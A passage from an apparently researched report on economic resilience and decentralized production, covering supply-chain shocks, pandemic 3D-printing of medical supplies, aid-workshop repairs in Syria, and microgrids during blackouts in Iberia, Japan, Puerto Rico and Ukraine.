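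The pandemic is a harder test because nearly every country got into trouble at about the same time. Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2020), in *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic*, modelled the loss of labour under lockdowns and found that bringing supply chains home would not, in general, have made countries more resilient, because lockdowns closed domestic suppliers too. Their VoxEU summary, *The role of global supply chains in the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond*, explains that domestic supply chains help a country whose lockdown is milder than its trading partners' and hurt one whose lockdown is stricter. This is more useful than a general rule that trade or home production is safer, because it takes into account where the failure is worst. Nobody knows that in advance, which is a reason to have suppliers in several places.

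Many countries could add suppliers without building anything at home. According to the OECD, the number of products that the average country bought from a needlessly narrow range of suppliers was 50% higher in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s. The OECD counts a range as needlessly narrow if it is, roughly, at least twice as concentrated as the world market for the product. Almost all of the increase occurred in countries outside the OECD. In 2017–19, only 52 of 4,839 traded products came from a single exporting country. For those 52, making the product at home may be the only way to get another supplier, unless there is a substitute.

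It is less clear whether governments should pay for the extra suppliers. *Supply Chain Resilience*, a 2023 paper by Gene Grossman, Elhanan Helpman and Hugo Lhuillier, examines when policy should favour backup suppliers and when it should favour safer domestic ones. A firm may spend too little on backups because its customers share the benefit. But a firm that keeps producing through a crisis also takes sales from rivals that have stopped, so it may instead spend too much. In one standard case, the right policy is to subsidise having several suppliers. With other patterns of demand, firms already overspend on resilience, and the government may do better to discourage backups and even to favour foreign suppliers, so the paper does not support buying at home in every case.

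### The first weeks of a shortage

The OECD's simulations use equilibrium models, in which prices move until supply matches demand in every market. If computer chips become scarce, their price rises, buyers use fewer and other factories make more. That may fairly describe what happens within a few years, but in the first few weeks, a carmaker without a chip worth a few cents has to stop the assembly line.

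Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, work out how much difference this makes. Suppose producers of integrated circuits, a $500 billion market, become 5% less productive. In the long run, circuits cost about 5% more, and the world loses

0.05 × $500 billion = $25 billion

In the short run, nobody can find other circuits, and 5% of everything that contains them goes unmade. Those final goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is

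0.05 × $5 trillion = $250 billion

The long-run loss depends on what the missing input costs, and the short-run loss depends on the value of everything made with it. The ratio of short-run to long-run loss is even higher for the cheapest chips, which cost almost nothing and go into almost everything. Elliott and Jackson add that making inputs harder to substitute isn't enough to fix an equilibrium model, because the model still leaves out workers who sit idle waiting for parts.

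The $250 billion is an upper bound. The actual figure is lower if some manufacturers buy the same part from several suppliers or use a design that doesn't need it. It also falls over the following weeks as rising prices shift the remaining chips to the products where they are worth most. The disaster studies are consistent with this. Barrot and Sauvagnat looked at results quarter by quarter and found that firms could hardly replace a missing input. Carvalho and colleagues looked over a year and found some substitution.

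This is a serious objection to the OECD's numbers, but it doesn't clearly favor buying at home, because sudden stoppages cost more than the models imply whether the broken supplier is foreign or domestic. Elliott and Jackson also show, however, that when transport becomes cheap, every buyer turns to the cheapest producer and the others disappear. With fewer producers that can fail, disruptions become rarer, but each one takes out most of the industry. A small, slightly more expensive local producer that survives in such a market is valuable as a backup, even if its customers never notice. This is probably the best argument for decentralized production in the research on trade, although an expensive producer on another continent would serve equally well as a backup.

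Deliberate cut-offs are another weak point, because an embargo is much more disruptive than a 10% increase in trading costs. Elliott and Jackson describe a country as powerful when it can shut down one of its own industries at little cost to itself and cause wide damage elsewhere. Their example is China's rare-earth metals and magnets. A buyer facing that threat has good reason to want a source that the other government cannot close, such as a domestic plant.

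These models treat a country with a thousand small workshops the same as a country with one enormous factory, as long as both buy from inside their borders. The results are therefore about relocalisation and provide little evidence about local production. The case for spreading risk should apply even more strongly to a town than to a country. But a town that opens a bakery and keeps trading with its neighbours is making a much milder change than any in the OECD's localised scenario.

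### How Ukrainian firms found new partners

Firms can limit a shock by finding new suppliers and customers, and the conflict in Ukraine shows how much this helps. In 2014, Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in the Donbas, two areas that had produced 18.2% of Ukraine's GDP. Within a few years, rail freight to and from the conflict areas had fallen to almost zero, while the rest of the country stayed free of fighting until 2022.

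*Supply Chain Disruption and Reorganization* (Korovkin, Makarin and Miyauchi, 2025) uses records of every rail shipment between Ukrainian firms before and during the conflict. Sales at firms that had traded directly with the conflict areas fell by 17% compared with sales at firms that had not, and the gap was still growing in 2018, when the sales data end. Firms that had lost suppliers found new ones elsewhere, but they also tended to lose customers in the peaceful parts of the country. Firms that had lost customers bought less, and some of their remaining customers left for firms with no ties to the conflict.

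That hurt the firms involved but helped the country, because work moved to producers that could still do it. Using a model based on the rail data, Korovkin and colleagues estimate that the broken supply links cost the peaceful regions 5.5% of their output. The loss would have been 8.4% if firms had been unable to change partners, so finding new ones prevented about a third of the damage. Actual output per person in those regions had fallen by 11% by the end of 2016, so the broken links may account for half of the decline.

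Even with a third of the damage gone, the remaining 5.5% loss is large. Some of the worst losses were close to the fighting, but manufacturing regions in the far west also had substantial losses. The new partners were mostly other Ukrainian firms, since the data cover shipments within the country, and they were useful because the conflict had not reached them. A local supplier in a region next to Donbas might have been a worse choice than a distant one.

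### If the failure is digital

All the recoveries described so far relied on systems that a digital failure could stop. Ukrainian firms had working telephones, banks and trains when they looked for new partners. In Japan, roads, railways and ports were largely back to normal within three weeks of the March 2011 earthquake, although electricity remained short into the summer. The OECD acknowledges that its modelling leaves out the payment system, and that dependence on payment links could matter at least as much as dependence on goods. It also warned that digital technology exposes supply chains to cyber risk and to reliance on a few global service providers.

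The gap between short-run and long-run losses is likely to be very wide for digital services. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary whom Elliott and Jackson quote, gave the example of electricity, which is about 4% of the economy. An economist who looked only at that share would conclude that losing 80% of it would cut output by about 3%, but Summers said "there wasn't really going to be much economy." Sign-in services, card payments and the AI service that a shipping company uses to plan its routes also cost little compared with the sales that depend on them. A service built into a firm's daily work probably resembles Barrot and Sauvagnat's hard-to-replace inputs more than standard ones, at least until staff can switch to another provider or go back to doing the job by hand.

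Much of the evidence in favour of trade also depends on shocks staying in one place. The OECD's shocks are independent of each other, and the disasters in Japan and the United States left most suppliers unharmed. A flaw in software used all over the world might leave very few suppliers unharmed. The pandemic is the closest comparison, and Bonadio and colleagues' rule carries over fairly well. Suppliers are safer wherever the failure is milder, whether that is at home or abroad. If it is equally bad everywhere, the safer suppliers are those that can work without the software, regardless of location.

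Nearby suppliers may have one advantage that none of these studies measures. When networks are down, a shopkeeper can walk to a workshop, see what it has in stock and promise to pay later, and the owner may agree because they know each other. The shopkeeper can't do this with a factory overseas. Buying nearby could therefore let people start replacing lost suppliers days or weeks sooner, in the early period when Elliott and Jackson's short-run losses are greatest. This only works if the workshop has materials, power and working machines.

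The studies apply more directly to an AI-driven slump, in which phones, trains and factories keep working. The main danger then is losing customers rather than suppliers. Japanese firms lost almost as much growth when disaster struck a customer as when it struck a supplier, and Ukrainian firms that lost their buyers shrank in every direction. A workshop that gets all its materials from within ten miles but sells to one distant manufacturer has no protection against losing that customer. It would be safer with more customers, including some far away whose incomes don't depend on the same employers.

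## What has local manufacturing delivered in emergencies?

The Ukrainian firms that recovered did so by finding suppliers that already made what they needed. In the spring of 2020 that was often impossible for hospitals, because hospitals all over the world wanted face shields, masks and ventilators at the same time. Tens of thousands of people, most of whom had never made medical supplies, tried to make them. Many used 3D printers, which build objects out of thin layers of plastic. This was the largest test so far of what small workshops can do at short notice. Aid workers in Syria and drone makers in Ukraine have carried out smaller ones.

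### From a design file to a finished part

The volunteers practised distributed manufacturing, a kind of decentralized production in which many workshops make the same product from a shared digital design. An engineer designs a part and publishes the file. Workshops download it, load their printers with the right plastic, print copies and clean or assemble them. Someone then has to test the parts and deliver them to the people who need them.

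Usually only some of these steps move closer to the user. *Distributed manufacturing* (Srai, Graham and colleagues, 2020) examined five products, from insoles to cell therapies, and found that expertise in product and process design stayed centralized for four of them. One of the five, a device that measures urine flow, could be printed by a patient at home in two hours. But its designers had to redraw parts that suited a mould and not a printer, and the circuit board still had to come from a conventional factory. A lighting company that printed most of its components bought the rest from Asia. Local production of these goods is therefore far from self-sufficient. The workshops also need the design file and software that can read it, which were easy to get in a pandemic but might not be in a digital failure.

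The best-known case began at a hospital in Chiari, near Brescia in northern Italy, which was using all its Venturi valves (small plastic parts that mix oxygen with air) and could not get more from the manufacturer fast enough. Bassi's *Italian makers take action* describes how Cristian Fracassi and colleagues from a local company, Isinnova, brought a 3D printer to the hospital, redrew the valve, and printed and tested copies. The printer, a cheap type that melts plastic thread, could not reliably make precise or sterile parts. The hospital instead chose valves made by sintering, which fuses powder and normally needs professional equipment. Isinnova never published the design file, and Fracassi advised people not to try anything similar at home.

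Isinnova did publish its next design, an adapter that turned a snorkelling mask into a breathing mask for patients. Brescia needed 500. On March 22 the company and a local fab lab (a shared workshop with digital tools) asked for help on Facebook, and within 24 hours makers had produced more than enough. Bassi, who runs a fab lab in Milan, recalls that afterwards nobody was sure how to check the quality of the parts, stop people from making too many or deliver them during a lockdown. Those tasks needed someone in charge, although the printing itself had been easy to spread among hundreds of strangers.

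Regional groups soon took on some of that work. In Sicily, makers and small companies formed Makers Sicilia, which met online to share news from hospitals and advice on certification, and helped buy materials. Engineers in Messina started Air Factories, which ran the island's scattered machines as a single factory. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Promise of Self-Sufficient Production* says "thousands" of mask adapters were donated to hospitals in the region. It credits the founder of a Sicilian fab lab for its account, and there seems to be no exact count. Cooper Hewitt's catalogue entry *Valve And Mask, Charlotte* says people worldwide have used 186,000 of the devices, but it gives no source, and the museum got its example from the designers.

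### Counting the volunteers' work

Estimates of output are typically uncertain. The largest tally comes from people who helped organise the effort. Cavalcanti, Cocciole and colleagues (2021), in *Design*, counted at least 48.3 million items from 86 countries between March and November 2020, about half of them face shields. Makers reported their own output, partly in weekly posts to a Facebook group, and the organisers questioned large claims and asked for photographs. America Makes, an institute that promotes 3D printing, estimated in *Assessing the Role of Additive Manufacturing* (2021) that Americans had 3D-printed about 53 million items between mid-February and mid-July. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for the study, and the estimate rests largely on a survey of 327 producers.

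The American total is higher than the worldwide one, even though it covers only printed goods made in one country over five months and the worldwide one also includes sewn and moulded goods. Cavalcanti and colleagues call the worldwide total a minimum, so both could be correct. The American total is physically possible, since it implies that about 33,000 machines each made 11 items a day, and many of the items were nasal swabs, which are tiny.

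Volunteers made tens of millions of items, which is impressive but small compared with the need. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite an estimate that a million health workers use about 14 million face shields in 90 days. At that rate, the 25 million shields they counted would have lasted a million workers a little over five months, and the world has tens of millions of health workers. One group developing a printed mask told America Makes that the first healthcare provider it spoke to wanted 100 million in the first month.

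The volunteers probably did the most good in places that the big suppliers neglected. US hospitals often buy through purchasing groups, which have a financial incentive to serve their largest customers first. *Stitching Together a Solution* (2021) reports that Make4Covid, a volunteer network, delivered 120,000 items in six months, many of them to rural hospitals, children's hospitals and the Navajo Nation. A few hundred face shields from the local high school could matter a great deal to a small clinic that had none, regardless of how much national demand they met.

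### What hospitals could and could not use

Early in the pandemic, anyone could post a design, and hundreds of people did. The Business Journal's *Additive Manufacturers Work to Bridge Gap in PPE Supply* reported that a repository run by the US National Institutes of Health had received 523 designs, of which 18 were under clinical review. By August 2020, reviewers at the Veterans Health Administration had judged 33 designs suitable for clinical use. The next table compares America Makes' production estimates with its findings about the products' use.

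| Product | Printed in the US, Feb–July 2020 | Use in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Face shield parts | 38.3 million | Wide, and staff could disinfect and reuse them |
| Nasal swabs for testing | 12.4 million | Accepted once reviewers had vetted designs and set test methods |
| Ear savers (straps that ease the pull of a mask) | 2.6 million | Wide, since they are not medical devices |
| Mask parts | 242,000 | Little |
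| Ventilator parts | 116,000 | Restricted, since they needed emergency authorisation |

The swabs were a success. A University of South Florida team and its partners designed, tested and printed swabs at an estimated 26 to 46 cents each, when commercial ones cost about a dollar and were hard to find. One doctor said that printed swabs had kept the hospital open.

Masks were a particular disappointment because they were what many makers most wanted to produce. A respirator has to seal against the wearer's face, while a face shield only has to stop droplets, and makers struggled to print respirators that passed fit tests. *A quantitative analysis of 3D printed face shields and masks during COVID-19* (Novak and Loy, 2023) found that a mask typically took five printed parts and about twice as much time and plastic as a face shield. A design competition produced two winning masks, but hospitals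 still preferred to sterilise and reuse the respirators they had.

Even a perfect printed mask would have needed filter material, which was scarce everywhere and which printers cannot make. A frame that held a smaller filter could stretch the supply. Printers could not make usable gloves or gowns either. Volunteers made about 8 million gowns by other methods, though some workshops first had to buy or build new equipment.

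Soon the printers ran short of materials too. A robotics teacher in Ohio queued for two hours at a local shop and was allowed two spools of filament, the plastic thread that most small printers use. Makers who did not know how long the shortage would last made it worse by buying as much as they could. Printers in separate garages ran short at the same time, like the ten bread plants with the same five suppliers.

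A vetted design also did not guarantee a good part. The head of a care home in Wisconsin sent approved mask designs to a high school that had printers. The school made the masks, but nobody could confirm their quality, so he decided not to risk his residents' lives on them.

People with sewing machines may have made more than all of this. JOANN, an American chain of fabric shops, said its customers made 400 million cloth masks. The figure is the company's own, and the masks were mostly for the public, not hospital wards. Even a quarter of that number would be more items than all the 3D printers in the American estimate made.

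### Printing against moulding

Many companies that began with 3D printing soon stopped using it. Honda printed face-shield frames at five of its plants, but could not make enough and switched to injection moulding, which forces melted plastic into a metal mould. The power-equipment company Eaton made the same switch.

Some invented numbers explain why. Suppose that a hundred printers each make one part an hour, or 2,400 a day altogether, at $3 a part. A mould takes 28 days and $20,000 to prepare. After that, one machine makes a part every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, at $0.50 each. The cost of n parts is then

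printing = 3n

moulding = 20,000 + 0.5n

and the two are equal at 8,000 parts.

| Parts needed | Printing: time and cost | Moulding: time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 hours, $1,500 | 28 days, $20,250 |
| 8,000 | 3 days, $24,000 | 31 days, $24,000 |
| 67,200 | 28 days, $201,600 | 51 days, $53,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 417 days, $3,000,000 | 375 days, $520,000 |

The printers deliver 67,200 parts before the mould makes its first, and their running total stays ahead until day 168. But the mould is cheaper for orders above 8,000 parts, which is less than four days of printing. For a large order, the sensible plan is to order the mould on the first day and print only until it is ready. Printing those 67,200 parts costs $168,000 more than moulding them would, but in an emergency that may be worth paying to avoid a four-week wait. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite face shield prices of 50 cents before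 the pandemic and $4.50 during it, so a producer with costs of $3 could have undercut the market in April and been far too expensive a year later.

Four weeks turned out to be a long time to prepare a mould for a simple part. TechRadar's *This firm is 3D-printing medical face shields to protect frontline staff* reports that Josef Prusa, whose Czech company makes 3D printers and released a popular face-shield design, expected moulding firms to take over within two weeks. Some firms needed less time. Plastics Technology's *Wittmann Battenfeld Customers Push Machines into Coronavirus Duty* reports that Mack, an Austrian moulder, went from the idea of making face shields on a Sunday to the first production parts the following Saturday. If the mould in the example also took six days, the printers would make only 14,400 parts before moulding began, and the moulded total would overtake the printed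 total on day 36.

Manufacturers also combined the two methods. According to its own account, *How a 3D printer template became 240,000 face shields*, the German manufacturer igus built a mould from a printed prototype of Prusa's shield and began mass production in less than a week. The snorkel-mask valve also moved from printing to moulding when an Italian moulder, Oldrati, took over production and promised hospitals 10,000. In both cases, printing saved time by supplying a design that people had already tried, even though most of the final parts were moulded. Large-scale printing continued for a while, however. Eurofound, an EU research agency, describes a Czech company, almost certainly Prusa's, that could make 2,000 shields a day and delivered about 250,000 between March and October 2020.

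So 3D printers are good at bridging a gap until mass production starts, which is very useful if mass production is still possible. In 2020 the moulding factories were undamaged, the electricity stayed on, the internet carried the files and couriers still delivered. An AI-driven failure that damaged one factory's machines would leave a similar gap. If a failure stopped industry across a region, the printers would have only the filament already in stock, and rebuilding industry from there would be far harder than bridging a gap.

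In the first row of the table, by contrast, printing 500 parts is both faster and much cheaper, whether or not there is an emergency. Few people urgently need a million copies of a part, but hospitals, farms and waterworks constantly need one or two to replace parts that have broken.

### Repairs in Syria

Field Ready, an aid organisation, has built its work around such parts. It began in Haiti with three 3D printers and an umbilical cord clamp that a local hospital went on to use, according to its own account in Elrha's *Field Ready DIP Final Reflections*. After the earthquake in Nepal, it saved up to 90% on basic medical supplies such as fetoscopes, which midwives use to listen to a baby's heartbeat, according to the Airbel Impact Lab. Field Ready also makes goods without 3D printing. In April and May 2020, it worked with a company in Fiji to make about 7,000 buckets, by its own count,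 and 2,400 of them went by ship to Vanuatu.

One of its products is an airbag for lifting rubble off people trapped in collapsed buildings in Syria. The designers first tried the inner tube of a vehicle tyre, then thick rubber floor mats, using only materials that any truck-repair workshop would have. Srai and colleagues report that the airbag cost a tenth as much as the imported equivalent. Although it was made locally, it depended on design data sent between Syria, Turkey, Britain and the United States.

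The best evidence on Field Ready's work is from hospitals in northwest Syria between 2020 and 2022. Mahrousa, Alhayes and colleagues (2023), in *Field Ready Case Study*, report that Field Ready repaired 215 medical devices and delivered 39 new products to 28 health facilities. Staff first worked out whether a local workshop could do each job well, and faster and more cheaply than the usual route. They then worked with local welders and technicians, using printers and other imported tools, while engineers abroad checked the designs online. Six weeks after delivery, 93% of the devices were working well, and Field Ready fixed the others.

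*Independent Evaluation of Field Ready's Innovation* (Tmmam, 2022) compared the cost and speed of local repairs to 83 devices with those of the traditional approach. The local repairs cost $6,773 instead of $20,123 and took 371 days in total instead of 664, or about $82 and four and a half days per device instead of $242 and eight days. These results call for caution because Field Ready commissioned the evaluation and hoped it would help raise money. Staff also chose jobs that looked cheaper to do locally, so the savings would not apply to everything a hospital buys.

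The cost figures also seem to leave out most of the expense of running the programme. The saving was about $160 per device. If that held for all 254 repaired and new items, the programme saved roughly $41,000, against a grant of a million Canadian dollars. The grant also paid for training and equipment, and returning an ambulance ventilator to service several days early may be worth far more than $160. But the savings on repairs could not come close to paying for the programme, so the case for it has to rest on treating patients sooner.

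When the grant ended in 2022, the work stopped. Hospitals wanted more repairs but had no money for them, and Field Ready had already concluded that it could not run the service as a business there. The workshops and their equipment are still in place, and trained technicians can fix small faults that need no new parts. The service lacked a paying customer, as local producers would in an AI-driven slump.

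### Dispersed workshops in Ukraine

Ukraine has had paying customers and a much stronger reason to spread production out. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, volunteers with 3D printers at home have made drone parts, casings and medical items for soldiers. Drone manufacturers have divided their work among many small sites, often secret ones, so that if a missile destroys one workshop, the others can keep running. The government reports that the country made well over a million drones in 2024. Outsiders can't easily check that figure or the volunteer networks' totals, because the makers have strong reasons to hide where they work.

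The war also suits small workshops because drone designs change quickly as each side learns to jam or shoot down the other's machines. In the printing example, a mould pays for itself after 8,000 parts, so it would not recover its cost if the design changed after 5,000.

Dispersing production protects it against missiles much better than against shortages. Many of the motors, batteries and cameras in Ukrainian drones have come from China, so an export ban could stop even undamaged workshops. Quality has also varied, and front-line units have often had to adjust or rebuild drones before flying them. An army that loses large numbers of drones every week can tolerate uneven quality more easily than a hospital that relies on ventilators.

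### Small factories that failed

Several well-funded companies have tried to run small factories profitably without an emergency driving up prices. The best-known failures are those of Adidas, Local Motors and Arrival, and the factories' small scale only partly explains them.

Adidas opened two highly automated "Speedfactories", in Germany and near Atlanta, to make running shoes close to the people who bought them. Each was supposed to make about half a million pairs a year, at a time when Adidas sold more than 400 million. In November 2019 the company announced that it would close both and use some of their methods at suppliers in Asia. The factories made shoes well, but they were too small and too specialised to be worth keeping. Their machines could make only a narrow range of shoes, while the Asian suppliers already had the materials, the skills and enough orders to keep expensive equipment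 busy.

Local Motors, an American company, printed large parts of its vehicles and planned to build them in "microfactories" near its customers. It closed in January 2022. Printing a vehicle body is slower than stamping one out of steel, which is a disadvantage at any large volume. But by the time it closed, the company's main product was a slow, self-driving shuttle bus, and there was so little demand for such buses from any manufacturer that a large factory would have lost money faster.

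Arrival, a British company, planned microfactories for electric vans and buses that would each cost about $50 million, a small fraction of the price of a normal car plant. It went public in 2021, valued at around $13 billion, and its British businesses went into administration in February 2024 without having reached mass production. Arrival ran out of money after trying to develop a van, a bus, a car, many of their components and a new way of assembling them with robots, all at once. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a working microfactory would cost to run. Scale did matter, though, because one small factory could never have repaid the cost of designing a van.

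All three companies needed their small factories to cover their costs every year. The pandemic volunteers didn't depend on income from their printers, which belonged to schools, universities, hobbyists and engineering firms that had bought them for other purposes. In the organisers' survey, 94% of the makers were unpaid. When the moulding machines caught up with demand, most of the printers could return to their previous uses.

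## Can local electricity keep essential services running?

The volunteers' 3D printers and the moulding machines that overtook them ran on grid electricity. Almost no modern factory can work without it. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers a long blackout the most likely route to global catastrophic infrastructure loss.

On April 28, 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power for up to 16 hours. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that most petrol stations could not pump fuel and that mobile phone masts worked only until their batteries ran down. *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) reports that electric water pumps failed at several hospitals in Portugal, which made dialysis impossible in the affected units. Health workers moved vaccines to a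 supermarket's refrigerators. Hospitals with generators kept their most important equipment running, but within five hours some major ones were dangerously low on fuel. Police had to escort the fuel trucks because the traffic lights were out.

Officials recorded eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Four were caused by people's substitutes for grid power, through fires or carbon monoxide from heaters or generators. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that 167 more people than usual died in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

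### How a microgrid runs alone

A microgrid is a local electricity network that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. It has its own generators or batteries, and usually a single switch joins it to the main grid. When the main grid's voltage or frequency leaves its normal range, the controls open the switch. Otherwise, the microgrid's few generators would have to power the whole district and would shut down from overload.

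Supply must match demand from moment to moment. If people switch on more equipment than the generators can handle, the generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. The controls respond by raising output, drawing on batteries or cutting off less important users. Keeping this balance is harder on a small network, where one large pump may be a tenth of all demand, than on a national grid, where the same pump would have no noticeable effect.

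When power returns to the main grid, the microgrid's voltage and frequency must match the grid's before the two are reconnected. Their voltages must also rise and fall in step, because connecting them out of step can send a huge current through the equipment and wreck it.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. Restarting a grid without outside power, called a black start, begins at a plant that can start on its own. This is often a hydroelectric dam, which needs little more than a battery and someone to open the water gates. That plant sends power along a line to start a larger plant. Operators connect customers a few at a time so that demand never exceeds supply, and then join the separately powered areas together.

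The alternative is to borrow power from a neighbour. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes how Spain restarted its grid with its neighbours' power and then added its own plants, while Portugal did the reverse. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, reports that Spain had a live line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and one from Morocco after 31 minutes, while Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, around four and five hours after the collapse. A line from Spain, connected at 18:36, sped up the rest of Portugal's recovery. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 04:00.

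Attempts to restart the grid locally failed in at least six parts of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation. Neighbouring areas had to restore their power. Plant operators and local network companies had trouble reaching each other by phone, and solar plants that nobody could control made the newly restarted areas unstable. The investigators want realistic black-start tests every three years and 24 hours of backup communications.

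AI played no part in this blackout, but a bad software update could leave a grid similarly without power but mostly undamaged. A failure across a whole continent would be much harder to recover from because no neighbouring grid could supply power. Every region would have to recover without outside power, which those six could not do.

### Why rooftop solar went dark

Spanish homes had about 2,400 megawatts of solar panels by the end of 2023, but most of them could not power those homes during the 2025 blackout. Energy Connects' *Why Spain's Rooftop Solar Owners Weren't Spared From the Blackout* (2025) describes a couple near Madrid who lost power even though they and their neighbours owned 200 panels on their building. The inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into the alternating current that homes use, switches off when the grid does. Otherwise it could electrify a line that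 a repair worker believes is dead. An ordinary inverter also needs the grid's alternating current to time its own, so it cannot run by itself in a blackout.

A switch that isolates the house from the grid solves the first problem, and an inverter that sets its own AC frequency solves the second. The Olive Press (2025) mentions a "backup box" for this purpose. Few people buy one where blackouts are rare. A family on an off-grid farm in Catalonia, with its own panels and batteries, did not learn of the blackout until many hours after it began.

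Rooftop solar may also have made the blackout slightly worse. The failure began with rising voltage, and investigators found that many small systems disconnected to avoid damage. Their owners then drew more power from the grid, which helped push the voltage higher. This was a common-cause failure, because thousands of independently owned systems responded to the same problem in the same way.

### Sendai, 2011

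One of the best-documented microgrids in a disaster belonged to Tohoku Fukushi University in Sendai, in the region hit by Japan's 2011 earthquake. *The Sendai Microgrid Operational Experience in the Aftermath of the Tohoku Earthquake*, by Hirose, Shimakage and colleagues, describes two 350-kilowatt gas engines, 50 kilowatts of solar panels and lead-acid batteries. The microgrid began as a research project on supplying power of different quality to different users, so its cost would be a poor guide to the cost of other microgrids. The main grid was down for 65 hours.

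| Users | Hours without power | Hours on the microgrid |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre | 0 | 65 |
| Clinic, laboratory and part of the nursing home | 10 | 55 |
| Hospital | 21 | 44 |
| Rest of the nursing home, with four people on ventilators | 23 | 42 |

The gas engines shut down automatically to prevent damage when the grid's voltage swung. An operator took three hours to reach the site and then could not start them because the batteries in their control system were flat. The main batteries powered the clinic until about 2 a.m. Around noon, the operator ran a temporary cable from another panel and started the engines. Two hours later, at the university's request, the operator rerouted power to the ventilator patients, whom the design had left out. Those patients must have had another power supply until then.

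Hirose and colleagues call the supply continuous and credit the microgrid with saving lives. Their timeline supports "continuous" only for the control centre. Still, almost two days of heat and power helped patients greatly in freezing weather. Although the microgrid generated power locally, nearly all its energy came from elsewhere, and it kept its fuel supply by luck. The tsunami wrecked the city's gas terminal, but a pipeline from the opposite coast survived.

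PrepareCenter's *Microgrids for disaster prep and recovery* lists other Japanese sites that kept their power, from a Tokyo business district to a single house. It presents them as examples of best practice, so we cannot tell from them how many microgrids failed.

### Puerto Rico after two hurricanes

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and full restoration took 328 days, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Casa Pueblo*. The mountain town of Adjuntas had no grid power for six months. The community group Casa Pueblo kept the lights on at its headquarters there with solar panels and batteries, according to Context's *In Puerto Rico, solar power microgrids boost hurricane resilience*.

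When Hurricane Fiona caused another island-wide blackout in 2022, Casa Pueblo's small microgrid ran for nine days, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Success Story—New Tool Connects Multiple Microgrids to Increase Community Resilience* (2023). By then Puerto Rico had about 45,000 rooftop solar installations, up from 5,000 before Hurricane Maria. The Independent describes a fire station that could still take emergency calls. Sunrun, a solar company with an obvious interest in promoting its systems, told Canary Media that many of its customers had more than 40 hours of backup power (*Most Puerto Ricans still in the dark after Hurricane Fiona*).

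Adjuntas has since added nearly 700 solar panels for 14 businesses, including a pharmacy and a bakery. Most homes in the town still depend on the grid, but in a blackout people can walk to a shop to buy medicine or charge a phone. The Honnold Foundation, a charity, helped install the system, and the US government gave nearly $4 million for research on software to link such microgrids. The businesses probably could not have paid for that research themselves. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers bring more reliable electricity to Puerto Rican microgrids* reports simulations in which linked microgrids kept each other running for at least a week.

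### Sizing a system for a clinic

Suppose a village clinic uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, about as much as a 1,000-watt heater uses in ten hours. The vaccine refrigerator uses 2 kWh, the lights 1, phones and a computer 1, an oxygen machine 4 and a water pump 2. With its 2 kWh, the pump raises about 5,000 litres of water from a well 50 metres deep.

Each kilowatt of panels gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day, and the system loses a quarter of the energy along the way, leaving 3 kWh. So 3.3 kilowatts of panels would cover an average day. But after a dark spell the battery would never refill, because the clinic would use everything the panels made. Assume that the battery must refill within four sunny days and that the clinic can use 80% of its capacity. Then

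battery = 10 × dark days / 0.8

panels = (10 + 10 × dark days / 4) / 3

At assumed prices of $400 per kWh of battery and $1,500 per kilowatt of panels, the system costs:

| Days without sun | Battery | Panels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 kWh | 4.2 kW | $11,250 |
| 2 | 25 kWh | 5.0 kW | $17,500 |
| 5 | 62.5 kWh | 7.5 kW | $36,250 |

Backup power for the last three days is expensive, but the clinic can avoid most of that cost. With a full water tank and a few oxygen cylinders, it could turn off the pump and the oxygen machine on dark days and use only 4 kWh a day. The two-day battery would then last five days.

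Real systems may have much less storage than the two-day clinic, which has 5 kWh per kilowatt of panels. The first phase of a microgrid in Castañer, another Puerto Rican mountain community, had 41 kilowatts of panels and 74 kWh of batteries, or 1.8 kWh per kilowatt, according to EESI's *Microgrids in Puerto Rico Keep Rural Communities Connected*. pv magazine Australia (2023) gives larger totals of 225 kilowatts and 500 kWh, but the ratio is similar. Such a system can get shops through a night but not a whole dark day of normal use. A large hospital uses thousands of times as much power as the clinic, so most hospitals rely on diesel.

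### Ukraine's small generators

Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations since October 2022. By the Ukrainian government's account, the attacks of spring 2024 alone took out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what the country needs on a cold winter evening. Small gas engines, such as one behind a waterworks, are barely worth a missile each, unlike large power stations, which are worth many. In 2024 the government therefore set a goal of one gigawatt of small gas-fired plants within the year, and foreign donors sent engines for water and heating companies.

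Households and shops also imported hundreds of thousands of petrol and diesel generators. These kept clinics, phone masts and shops running through power cuts that lasted many hours a day. A small generator gets about 3 kWh from a litre of diesel, so in mid-2024 the fuel alone cost around four times the household price of grid electricity. It is hard to say how many services the small plants kept running, because publishing a detailed list would help Russia choose targets.

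The planned gigawatt was about a ninth of what Ukraine had lost that spring. Ukraine could import up to 1.7 gigawatts from the European Union for most of 2024, and slightly more from December. Small gas engines also need a working gas network, which Russia has attacked. Small plants were a good way to keep the water running under bombardment, but most of the country's power still had to come through the large grid.

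### Electricity from wood and old cars

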